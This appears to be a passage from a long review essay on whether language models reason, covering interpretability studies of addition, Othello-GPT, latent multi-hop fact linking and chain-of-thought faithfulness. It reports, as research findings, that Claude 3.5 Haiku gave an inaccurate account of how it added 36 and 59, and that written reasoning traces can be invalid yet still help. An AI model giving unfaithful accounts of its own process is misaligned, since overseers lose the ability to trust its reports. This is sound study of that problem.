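Each pair gives a number's position on a circle, like a dial with T steps. On the ten-step dial, 36 points to 6 and 59 points to 9. The term a adds a straight line, which stretches the circle into a helix.

We can add two numbers on a dial by adding their angles, a method researchers call the "Clock" algorithm. A ten-step dial gives the last digit of 36 + 59. Each step is 36°, so 6 is at 216° and 9 is at 324°. These add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of 5. On a hundred-step dial, 36 is at 129.6° and 59 is at 212.4°. These add up to 342°, the position of 95.

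In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the helices for the two numbers being added to the last position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then produce a helix for the sum, and later MLPs use it to produce the answer. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the hidden state for a number with the matching point on their fitted helix, most of the hidden state's effect on the answer remained, so the model seems to use the information in the helix.

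They couldn't isolate the step that turns two helices into one, which is the addition itself. They suspect that the model uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. The evidence was also weaker for Llama3.1-8B, and they say the Clock may be only one of several methods that models use. GPT-J got only 80.5% of these sums right and Llama3.1-8B got 98%, whereas a perfect Clock would get them all right.

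### 36 + 59 in Claude

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths. One estimates that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 is somewhere near 92. The other finds the last digit, 5, using what amounts to a memorized entry for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9". Together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply was that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the textbook method. They found no sign that it had used this method.

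This method can be exact, even though it may look like guesswork with a correction. Any ten consecutive whole numbers contain exactly one that ends in a given digit, such as 5. So if one path always gives ten consecutive numbers that include the sum, and the other always gives the sum's last digit, together they determine the sum. A machine built this way would provably never make a mistake.

### Two descriptions of the same neurons

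The bag of heuristics and the Clock may partly describe the same thing. Suppose a neuron's input follows a wave that repeats every ten numbers and peaks at 8. The neuron responds most to numbers ending in 8, about 80% as strongly to those ending in 7 or 9, and least to those ending in 3. Someone who sorts neurons by the problems that activate them most would label this one "ends in 8", while someone who fits waves to it would call it part of the Clock.

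A slower wave could look like a rule about a range. If it repeats every hundred numbers and peaks at 65, it is high for numbers from about 50 to 80, and again from 150 to 180. We can test this, because a neuron that fires only for the second range can't be responding to that wave alone.

The two accounts don't match completely. Nikankin and colleagues looked for rules based on remainders after division by 7 or 13, among others, and none of the helix's dials gives those remainders. They think wave-like features are only part of a more complex mechanism. They also studied all four arithmetic operations, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix captured less of what models use in multiplication and division than in addition.

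Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, provide the best link between the accounts, although they don't present it as a reconciliation. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, even though it represents the months in a circle and might have moved six places around it.

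They showed this by copying hidden states between questions. When they copied a state from the question about August into an ordinary addition problem, the model answered 14. For the month questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, this method recovered the correct sum in 63% of cases. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

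In the layer where the addition happens, the model relies mainly on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's MLP. They fall into groups, each handling a different period (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100). Removing all 28 cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that MLP cut it only to 86%.

Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and removing both makes the model more likely to give a neighboring number. Each could be seen as a heuristic, but both belong to the two-step dial, and the other groups of neurons do the same job on their own dials. So although each of the 28 neurons looks like a separate rule, together they look like a method of addition. Feucht and colleagues warn that other models may work differently.

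### Small networks that add exactly

The clearest evidence of an algorithm comes from small networks trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as hours do, so 8 + 6 is 2 on a 12-hour clock. The Clock algorithm comes from 2023 work on such a network by Neel Nanda and colleagues. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes how the network first memorized its training examples and later switched to adding on a circle, which also worked for sums it hadn't seen.

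Later experiments confirm that such networks depend on very few waves. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) removed everything from the MLP's activity except its average and five wave components, and the network still solved the task. Those components were also necessary. The network in *Assign and Add* (2026) had a more complicated task, but a separate part of it did the modular addition, and the neurons in that part followed the predicted waves almost perfectly.

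Some small networks learn the "Pizza" algorithm instead of the Clock. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), the way a model splits numbers into tokens also affects which representations it learns. If the model has to write a sum in several tokens, producing each token is a modular addition problem, and circular representations appear. If the sum fits in one token, several strategies work, and the representations depend on details of the training method.

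These networks are also a poor guide to how a language model would handle larger numbers, because modular addition uses a fixed set of numbers. A clock with 97 hours allows only 97 × 97 = 9,409 addition problems, so a method that solves them all has no larger problems to generalize to.

### What makes it an algorithm?

The case of 36 + 59 suggests that simple rules can make up an algorithm. To count as one, they need to cover every problem and combine in a way that always selects the right answer. The rules in Llama3-8B don't meet either condition, because some neurons don't fire when they should and the neurons' combined output sometimes favors a wrong answer. If the rules met both conditions, it would be hard to deny that the model had an algorithm for subtraction, however many neurons it used.

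A table of every sum below 1,000 would also pass this test, and looking up an entry is an algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word. Someone who uses the algorithmic criterion will want another condition that rules out the table.

#### Working beyond the training range

Longer numbers are a natural test because column addition works for numbers of any length, while a table of stored sums doesn't. Models often fail this test. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes a small Llama model trained further on arithmetic. Researchers could read the last digits of the two numbers from its hidden states, but could barely read the last digit of their sum. Even when the model's internal representation of numbers improved, its accuracy collapsed on sums with more digits.

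As the paper points out, this test checks both whether the model can represent longer numbers and whether it can apply the procedure to them. A cash register with room for eight digits follows an algorithm even though it can't add ten-digit numbers, and its maker could add two more columns that work just like the others. For a network, we would want to know whether its method would still work if it received a good representation of the larger numbers. A rule for carrying could be applied again to each extra digit, but a set of dials that goes up to 100 would need new dials.

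Failure on longer numbers counts against a general method for addition, but not against an algorithm for small numbers. Success would be stronger evidence, because no list of rules about particular ranges could cover numbers of every length.

#### Using the same parts again

Reuse is easier to find. The 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B are used for calculations with months, weekdays and hours, as well as for plain addition. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is active in unexpected places, including a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes should end at minute 45. It is also active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model can work out the year of publication from the volume number and the year the journal began. When the researchers replaced this feature with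 the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

A rule stored only for the text "36 + 59 =" couldn't do this. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) found another kind of reuse. They took the parts of a small network that added six-digit numbers, copied them into a larger network, and trained that network mostly on subtraction. The larger network used the copied parts for both addition and subtraction. In Llama3-8B, by contrast, roughly 45% of the neurons important for each operation were not shared with the other operations.

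Reuse shows that a part responds to the numbers and not the wording around them, which distinguishes it from memorized text. It doesn't show that the whole procedure is reliable. The feature for 6 and 9 is like an entry in a table, and the same table can be used for many purposes. I still give reuse considerable weight, because a method that works on months, hours and journal volumes probably covers untested cases too.

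#### Steps in order

The "unordered combination" of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues describe could still be an algorithm, since many algorithms have steps that can run in parallel. For example, if we know a number's remainders after division by 2 and by 5, we know its last digit, and it doesn't matter which remainder we find first. A number that is odd and leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 must end in 3.

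The models' work still has some order, since the numbers have to reach the last position before any neuron there can combine them. In the months question, the model computes 14 before it computes February, and changing the first result changes the second. This is closer to what people mean by reasoning in steps than anything in the sum 6 + 8. Anyone who requires ordered steps should say whether they mean an order of this kind or any order at all, which every network with more than one layer has.

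#### A short description

An algorithm usually has a short description, such as "Add the angles on each dial and read off the answer." A list of 3,200 neurons with the problems that activate each one is long. We can also infer more about new cases from a short description, which is a good reason to prefer it when it is accurate.

But a description's length depends partly on how much the researcher has understood. If nobody had noticed the dials, the 28 neurons would also have been described as a list. A short description may also leave things out. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with fitted waves, the model kept only about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs. Counting neurons doesn't measure length well either, because each has thousands of parameters. Column addition contains a small table of single-digit sums, so we can't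 rule out a procedure as an algorithm just because parts of it are memorized.

### The same argument over Othello

A similar dispute arose over Othello-GPT, the network that K. Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves. When an Othello player traps her opponent's pieces between two of her own, the trapped pieces flip to her color. A network that predicts legal moves might keep track of the whole board, although its input contains only the names of squares.

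To find out, K. Li and colleagues trained probes to read the contents of each square from the hidden states. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* explains that this was not convincing at first because simple probes did badly, and the more powerful ones that succeeded might have computed the board state themselves. Neel Nanda and colleagues then trained simple probes to detect "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, and these were right 99.5% of the time. When Nanda's team changed the network's internal record of the board, its moves changed to match. The essay's author, who had been skeptical, tried with others to disprove the result and failed.

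In 2024, student researchers studied how the network computes what is on each square and found neurons that follow very specific rules. One marks three squares as "yours" if a player has just moved to A4 and there are pieces on B4 and C4. Another marks B4 as empty if B4 doesn't appear before A4 in the list of moves. Individual rules can be wrong or contradict each other, but together they nearly always get the board right. The students conjectured that the network combines many such rules instead of following a neat algorithm.

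On that account, the network has a model of the board in its hidden states and computes it with a bag of heuristics, so the claims about a world model and about heuristics are compatible. A person could likewise use a hundred rules of thumb about where roads usually go to keep an accurate map of a city up to date.

The heuristics do limit what kind of model it is. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* compares it to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets fairly well by adding circles upon circles. A person who knows how pieces flip could soon play on a ten-by-ten board, but rules about specific squares such as A4 and B4 would be little help there. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that models like this one represent the world, but concede that thousands of separate rules may make the behavior "less psychological" than a few rules for pursuing a goal would.

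### People use heuristics too

*LLMs and World Models, Part 2* suggests that people probably solve problems with a mixture of abstract models and heuristics. Many people would work out 36 + 59 by adding 60 to 36 and subtracting 1. This shortcut helps only because 59 is close to a round number, but someone who chooses such shortcuts to suit the problem is surely reasoning.

Another conjecture in the essay is that people have to find general rules because they have too little memory and energy to learn enormous numbers of special ones. On this view, a large network can store so many special rules that it seldom needs general ones. If this is right, the important difference is what happens when no heuristic works. A person can then go back to adding in columns. These studies made the model answer at once, so none of them tested whether it has a slower method to fall back on. A model that can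 write out its steps may have one.

### What follows for reasoning

Under the behavioral criterion, only the scores matter. GPT-J gets about one in five two-digit sums wrong and would probably fail any reasonable standard, while Llama3.1-8B gets one in fifty wrong. The heuristics matter only as a warning that a model may fail on problems outside the test, such as sums with longer numbers.

Whether a language model meets the algorithmic criterion depends on what the criterion requires. If it requires exact rules, as Lawrence and Maasch do, none of these models has been shown to meet it, even for addition. If it requires the method taught in school, Claude 3.5 Haiku fails even when its answer is right. That version seems too narrow, because a cash register that works in binary would fail too. A more sensible version would require general parts, used in many settings, that combine to give the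 right answer reliably. Llama-3.1-8B comes fairly close when it works out the time of day a few hours from now, with 97% accuracy. It does less well with months, at 82%.

Addition is one of the few tasks for which researchers have much of the evidence that the mechanistic criterion requires. Removing the 28 neurons ruins the model's addition, so the model does rely on them, unlike the supposed carry state that Sutter, Yao and colleagues found. In the months task, Feucht and colleagues have not explained how the model does the second step, turning 14 into February.

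## Do models link facts internally before they answer?

When Llama worked out which month comes six months after August, it computed 14 as an intermediate result, a number that was in neither the question nor the answer. Researchers can look for the same kind of intermediate result outside arithmetic by using questions that link two facts. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a person would first identify the singer as Stevie Wonder and then recall that his mother's name was Lula.

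Researchers call each of these steps a hop, and the unstated link between them, Stevie Wonder, the bridge entity. Latent multi-hop inference means combining the facts inside the network without writing down the bridge. In symbols, the question is

r₂(r₁(e₁)) = e₃

Here e₁ is the song, r₁ takes a song to its singer, r₂ takes a person to their mother, and e₃ is Lula. The bridge is r₁(e₁).

Two-hop questions became the standard test case for practical reasons. The experimenter knows the bridge in advance, and because the text never mentions it, any sign of it in the hidden states must come from the model. The experimenter can also ask about each fact separately to check whether the model failed to combine the facts or just didn't know them. The model usually has to answer in a single forward pass.

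The answer also matters to people who want to correct a model's facts. If the model looks up Stevie Wonder's mother each time, correcting that one fact should correct every answer that depends on it. But if the model has stored the longer fact separately, it will still give the old answer after the correction.

### Looking for Stevie Wonder

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on 45,595 questions of 52 types. To test the first hop, they took the hidden state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and converted it into token probabilities as if it came from the network's last layer. They then checked whether the first token of "Stevie Wonder" was more probable than after "the singer of 'Thriller'". It was more probable in about 70% of cases, compared with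 the 50% expected by chance.

The title "Superstition" might be enough to trigger recall of Stevie Wonder, whatever the question asks about the song. So Yang and colleagues also compared "the singer of 'Superstition'" with phrases such as "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". In the smallest model, the right phrase gave the higher probability in up to 63% of cases, compared with 71% when they changed the song. The relation therefore has some effect, though the title alone probably explains part of the result.

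For the second hop, they adjusted the hidden state to strengthen the recall of Stevie Wonder and checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to those it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened in about 60% of cases. Both tests succeeded together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance.

The 40% figure doesn't show that the two hops tend to work together on the same questions. If success on one test had nothing to do with success on the other, we would still expect both to succeed in 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of cases. Results also varied widely by question type, and for up to 23% of types, both tests succeeded more than 80% of the time. Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second.

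These models date from 2023, and Yang and colleagues warn that the route they measured may not be what mainly determines the answer.

### Right answers without the bridge

Suppose a model has to name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The year was 1984 and the country was the United States. But a model could give the right answer without working out the year, because Johansson's name and "United States" appear together in many documents.

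Several members of the same team later built a test called SOCRATES to exclude such shortcuts. They removed questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training text, and questions a model could get right by guessing. They gave the remaining 7,232 cases to 41 models and scored each model only on questions where it knew both facts. The best models combined the facts about 80% of the time when the bridge was a country, but only about 5% of the time when it was a year.

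A general method for chaining facts should work about as well with years as with countries, as long as the model knows the facts. The gap between the two suggests that these models had learned to chain facts through some kinds of bridge and not others. Countries are the subject of many sentences about capitals, currencies and leaders, so models may get more practice at starting from a country than from a year.

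*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models carry out multi-step tasks, describes supporting evidence from inside the models. When a model really combined two facts, researchers could usually find a representation of the bridge between them in its hidden states. When a question was open to shortcuts, the model skipped this step. Removing the shortcuts cut performance by nearly a factor of three.

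### Facts that nobody could have memorized

Nobody can search all of a commercial model's training text, so some shortcuts may have survived the filtering. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by inventing the facts. They trained four models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o) on statements about fictional people, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked the models where Russ's spouse was born.

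There were 693 such chains. For 450 of them, the training data included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts. The models learned these facts and could combine them when allowed to write out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

The models succeeded when one of the facts was real. After learning that Kevin's favorite programming language is Python, a model could often correctly identify the creator of Kevin's favorite language. No document in its original training data could have linked this Kevin to Python's creator, so the model can't have memorized the answer.

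The models also succeeded when both invented facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. The training-document result is weaker evidence, because a document that contains both facts puts Russ close to Showing, and the model might simply learn to associate the two names.

Balesni and colleagues argue that testing only real facts might lead researchers to credit a model with an ability it doesn't have, while testing only invented facts might lead them to conclude that models can't combine facts at all. A model meets a real fact in many documents and forms during its original training. The invented facts came later and only in a few dozen paraphrases, so the model may have stored them in a less usable way.

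### Reaching the second fact in time

A network runs its layers in a fixed order, which may explain some of these failures. Suppose a model identifies Stevie Wonder at layer 20 but can look up his mother only at layer 10. Layer 10 has already run by the time the model identifies him, so it can't look up his mother.

Pan and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Biran and others, which found that early layers identified the bridge and later layers used it to find the answer. In many failures, the model identified the bridge too late. The researchers then tried "back-patching", which means copying a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one and running the rest of the network again. This let the model reuse layers it had already passed, and it corrected some errors.

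Balesni and colleagues tested whether the order of the facts explained the failure by training Llama 3 8B to store the first facts in its early layers and the second facts in later ones. The model still performed at about chance on the invented chains. They point out that even facts placed at random would be in the right order about half the time, so order alone couldn't have explained their results.

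In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a more detailed explanation, based on a small eight-layer network they trained from scratch on made-up symbols. The network learned every fact separately, but only some facts also appeared in two-hop training examples. I will call those facts practiced and the others isolated. Zhang and colleagues then tested the network on new combinations of facts.

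| First fact | Second fact | Result on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Practiced | Practiced | Success |
| Isolated | Practiced | Success, after longer training |
| Practiced | Isolated | Failure |
| Isolated | Isolated | Failure |

So only the second fact needed practice. For a question about one fact, such as who Stevie Wonder's mother is, the network's lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only pass it on. In a two-hop question, the lower layers identify Stevie Wonder, and the upper layers have to look up his mother, which they never learned to do for isolated facts.

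Two changes helped. First, Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers on the isolated facts in the form of hidden states, so these layers learned to do the lookup themselves. Second, they ran the text through the same layers twice, so the second lookup could use the layers that already stored the fact. The second change builds into the network roughly what back-patching does by hand.

Their explanation fits the Kevin example, where the second fact, about Python's creator, is the real one. Web text probably gives a model plenty of practice at using that fact after identifying Python from a description. The explanation might also account for why storing the facts in the right order didn't help Llama, since its later layers may not have learned to look up a person's birthplace from the representation the earlier layers produced. Nobody has tested this directly, and an eight-layer network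 trained on symbols may not behave like a language model.

### A single step that looks like two

A correct answer to a question that combines facts in a new way doesn't prove that the network took two steps. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, found a way for small networks to give such answers in a single step.

They added one kind of training example, which they call an identity bridge. Along with "Superstition, singer → Stevie Wonder" and "Stevie Wonder, mother → Lula", the network also had to learn "Stevie Wonder → Stevie Wonder". (The names are illustrative, as the experiments used abstract symbols.) Without the identity bridge, the networks couldn't answer new two-hop questions. Nothing built into a network makes it treat the name it outputs and the name it reads as the same person. Ordinary language models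 presumably learn this from text that repeats names.

The effect appeared even in a simplified one-layer network that, for each possible output, adds up a score from each word in the question. The following example uses made-up numbers to show how that could work.

| Word in the question | Stevie Wonder | Michael Jackson | Lula | Katherine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superstition | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| singer | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
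| mother | −4 | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| All three | 0 | −2 | 3 | 2 |

Stevie Wonder has the highest score, 4 points, with only the first two words, but Lula has the highest score with all three. The words "singer" and "mother" only select the kind of answer. Lula scores higher than Katherine, Michael Jackson's mother, because "Superstition" adds a point to Lula's score, even though the network was never shown the song and Lula together.

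This is because training favors solutions in which similar inputs share the same structure. For the input "Stevie Wonder", the model has to give high scores to both Stevie Wonder and Lula. It also has to give Stevie Wonder a high score for the input "Superstition", so the two inputs end up with similar scores and the preference for Lula carries over. Without the identity examples, the two inputs have no output in common, so the preference doesn't carry over, and Lula and Katherine tie.

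Lin and colleagues call this a shortcut rather than step-by-step inference. Multi-layer networks behaved similarly. They were nearly perfect with only one first-hop relation and got steadily worse as the number rose to nine. When Lin and colleagues trained larger language models further on such facts, correct two-hop answers were also associated with a direct link between the starting point and the answer.

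This is a problem for Balesni and colleagues' claim that success with invented facts gives "definitive evidence" of latent reasoning. Using invented facts rules out memorized answers, but learning that Kevin likes Python could also give "Kevin" some of Python's associations, including its creator. The model would then have combined the facts during training and would need only one lookup to answer the question. Researchers have to look inside the model to find out whether it goes through Python when it answers.

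### Replacing Texas

Lindsey and colleagues did this with the unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They built a more readable copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation out of features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to recognizable concepts. In this copy, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Other features, active for the word "capital", prepared the model to name a capital city. Together, the Texas and capital features led to "Austin". The copy also had a direct link from Dallas to Austin, which is the shortcut.

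To test this account, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the real model and activated the California features, which they had recorded from a similar sentence about Oakland. The original sentence was unchanged and still mentioned Dallas, but the model now answered "Sacramento". When they activated the features for Georgia instead, it answered "Atlanta".

This is a convincing interchange intervention. Some swaps work only because researchers trained a map to make them work, as with the supposed carry state in Llama. Here the features came from a method that used no information about the swaps. The new answers are also the ones a two-step procedure would give, and the direct link from Dallas can't explain them because it favors Austin.

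But the experiment covers a few sentences in a small model from 2024. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The swap also doesn't show how much the two-step route contributed to the original answer. The shortcut might have been enough to produce "Austin" without the swap.

Anthropic's later paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looks at what such intermediate results have in common. It draws on a neuroscience theory that many separate brain processes share information through a "global workspace". The researchers looked for something similar in their Claude models, using a tool they call the Jacobian lens.

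Yang and colleagues had read the middle layers as if they used the same format as the last one. The Jacobian lens corrects for the difference. For each layer ℓ, it measures how a small change in that layer's hidden state h_ℓ affects the final hidden state at the same or a later position, and averages the result over a thousand texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Multiplying a hidden state by J_ℓ translates it into the format of the last layer, where we can read which words it makes the model more likely to output, now or later. Averaging picks out concepts the model is generally ready to output, even if it doesn't output them in the current text. Only a few such concepts are strongly active at any moment, and some, like Texas in the earlier example, appear in neither the question nor the answer.

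The researchers can also swap two concepts by exchanging the strengths of their directions in the hidden state and leaving the rest of the state unchanged. According to Anthropic, once a swap makes "France" active, the model can use it to recall the capital, the currency or the continent. If so, the model can use the same bridge to answer different questions, and the bridge isn't part of a special circuit for capitals.

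When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning. This adds to the evidence from the swaps by suggesting that the model normally depends on the representations and doesn't merely respond when someone changes them. But because the researchers suppressed all of them at once, the test can't show what any particular one did. The lens also covers only single-token concepts, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network.

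### Longer chains

It is harder to defend the idea that a model finds one fact after another when a question has more than two hops. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, both small and fairly old, on questions with up to four hops. They copied hidden states into a separate prompt that got the model to describe their content, and recorded the first layer at which each entity became readable.

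On two-hop questions, the bridge came before the answer, as expected. In Llama, the bridge became readable around layer 5 on average and the answer around layer 10. On four-hop questions, however, the final answer was readable at about layer 4, slightly before the first bridge, so the model can't have derived the answer from that bridge. Liu and colleagues call this reversal layer-order inversion.

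They suggest that the early layers recall many loosely related facts at once, including possible answers, and that later layers select among them. The early recall acts as a rough first guess at the answer. When they corrupted the early hidden states where this guess appears, the right answer became less likely, and the effect was larger for longer chains and for the weaker model. So the early guess seems to influence the answer. But the method may miss a bridge that the model has already found and is using in some other form, so the inversion doesn't prove that the bridges play no part.

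Judging by their answers, more recent models are much better at these questions. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. He died at 86, so the answer is radon. The facts in each chain have little to do with each other, and always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right, while Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of them and 34% of the three-hop questions. Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions.

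The best scores came from adding filler after the question, in the form of the numbers from 1 to 300.

| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

The filler contains no information about the question, and the model doesn't write it, so it can't hold intermediate results as a chain of thought does. It gives the network more positions at which to compute but adds no layers, so the longest possible sequence of steps stays the same.

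Gemini's figures are less certain than the others because its reasoning can't be switched off. Greenblatt had to work around this, and estimates a bit less than a 10% chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated the score.

He also tried questions that need several facts but not in sequence. In January 2023, Leo Gao had predicted that models would keep struggling to combine facts without a chain of thought. One of Gao's test questions was to add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which Euler died. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered it correctly 128 times out of 128. On a larger set of such sums, Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% and Gemini scored 89.0%. When the question asked for the element whose atomic number equaled the sum, their scores fell to 7.3% and 36.0%.

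Opus 4.5 almost always gets single facts of this kind right, so a lack of knowledge about the elements doesn't explain its failures. It can find two numbers and add them, but it can rarely use the result to look up something else in the same pass. Llama often failed at the same step with months. This fits the idea that models run out of usable layers, though Greenblatt measured only answers and didn't examine the models' internal activity.

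Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested a different skill, linking facts that are all in the prompt. Three statements gave people's birth years, and three more each said that another person was born in the same year as one of them. The model had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained from scratch on a trillion tokens, scored about 50%, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

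These were base models, trained only to predict text. In Greenblatt's tests, Opus 4.5 followed chains of two and three facts perfectly when the prompt contained tables of the facts and repeated the problem. So Allen-Zhu's result is evidence about what a fairly small model learns from plain text, but it doesn't show a limit on language models in general, or whether a model can link facts that it has to recall from its parameters.

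### Are two lookups in a row reasoning?

A successful intervention like the one on Texas shows that the model composed an answer from parts on that type of question, but not that it does so on other types. The same model may go through the bridge for states and capitals, rely on an association for film stars and countries, and fail on questions about years.

Combining two facts to reach an answer may not be enough to count as reasoning. A database can find a song's singer in one table and his mother in another, but few people would say that it reasons. The phrase "the mother of the singer of" also specifies which lookups to make and in what order. A detective, by contrast, has to work out which facts are relevant before she can combine them.

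Still, the conclusion follows logically from the two facts. If Stevie Wonder sings "Superstition" and his mother is Lula, then the singer's mother is Lula. Someone who counts the step from rain to wet streets to slippery streets as reasoning would need a good reason to exclude this. I would count it as very simple reasoning, provided the system uses the first result to get the second.

Under the behavioral criterion, it doesn't matter whether the model uses the bridge. If the suitable range is two-hop questions answered without written steps, none of these models does well enough, although some do well on particular types. But the criterion gives no reason to forbid written steps, and with them Opus 4.5 got 96.8% of Greenblatt's questions right. Someone who holds this criterion can therefore treat the failures as a limit on immediate answers.

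If the algorithmic criterion requires a system to find the bridge and then use it, it excludes the one-step networks that Lin and colleagues describe. A direct link from "Superstition" to "Lula" is too much like the habit of Boghossian's depressive. Claude 3.5 Haiku's route through Texas meets the requirement. It would satisfy Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum only if the same rule worked whatever the facts were about. The difference between the SOCRATES results for countries and years is evidence that most models had no such rule in 2024.

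The mechanistic criterion requires an internal state that carries the intermediate result and changes the answer when replaced. The Dallas experiment found such a state, so we can say that Haiku reasoned in those few sentences, with some doubt about how much the shortcut contributed. Gemini 3 Pro's answers in Greenblatt's test are much harder to explain by association, but we can't yet say the same of them because nobody has published a comparable study of that model's internals.

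## Do intermediate steps show how the answer was reached?

Suppose a model writes "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" before it answers. This chain of thought is hard to place among the three criteria. It is output, so it counts as behavior, but the program also feeds it back into the network, so it is part of the process that produces the answer. It also reads like a report of that process. That report may be inaccurate, so researchers may still have to search the model's hidden states for a representation of Texas.

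People who ask whether a model's steps are "real" may have any of these questions in mind:

- *Validity*: does each step follow from what came before, and do the steps lead to the answer?
- *Causal role*: would the answer have been different if the steps had been different?
- *Faithfulness*: do the steps report what the network did to reach the answer?

If a pupil copies 95 from the back of the book and then writes out a correct column addition, her steps are valid but didn't produce her answer. If she makes two mistakes that cancel out, her steps are invalid but did produce it. If a friend tells her which method to use and she carries it out without mentioning him, her steps are valid and produced the answer, but they don't show how she chose the method. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 was valid but not faithful, because the steps it described weren't the ones that produced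 its answer.

### Mazes with the wrong working

Pages of loose English are hard to check for validity, so Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, used mazes and a standard search algorithm called A*. A* scores each cell it considers by adding the number of moves from the start to the distance to the goal if there were no walls. A cell three moves from the start, and four columns and two rows from the goal, scores 3 + 6 = 9. The algorithm always explores the lowest-scoring cell next. It prints a line whenever it adds a cell to its list of cells to explore or finishes with one, and these lines make up the trace. A program can replay the trace and catch any illegal step, such as a move into a wall.

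A team at Arizona State University trained small transformers from scratch on 500,000 mazes with correct paths. For each maze, one model also got the A* trace, and another got a trace from a different maze. The team then tested the models on new mazes of the same type.

| Training data | Mazes solved | Valid traces among solved mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | no traces |
| Paths and correct traces | 79.9% | 97.7% |
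| Paths and traces from other mazes | 83.3% | 0% |

The gap was larger on more open, cave-like mazes, where the model trained on correct traces solved 56.2% and the one trained on mismatched traces solved 89.1%. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to successful attempts, then raised the correct-trace model's score to 89.1% too, but the share of its solutions with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

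So a model can benefit from writing a trace whose content has nothing to do with the problem. The model trained on correct traces may still have used the content of its own, because the traces it learned from were informative about the maze and the mismatched ones were not. To find out, we would have to alter its trace while it is solving a maze. The figure of 97.7% is also rather high, given that one illegal line makes a whole trace invalid. In a separate run, however, the share of correct solutions with valid traces fell from 87.9% on mazes as hard as those in training to 51.8% on the hardest mazes.

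Mixing the two kinds of trace lowered accuracy when a small share were mismatched, but accuracy recovered as that share approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that it matters more for traces to be consistent than correct. Their conclusion doesn't explain why an irrelevant trace should help at all.

### Dots instead of words

Extra tokens may simply give the network more room to compute. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested this with a puzzle about lists of digit pairs, such as 01, 10, 73 and 27. The task is to decide whether any three pairs sum to zero in both digits, keeping only the last digit of each sum. Here 10, 73 and 27 do, since 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both make 10.

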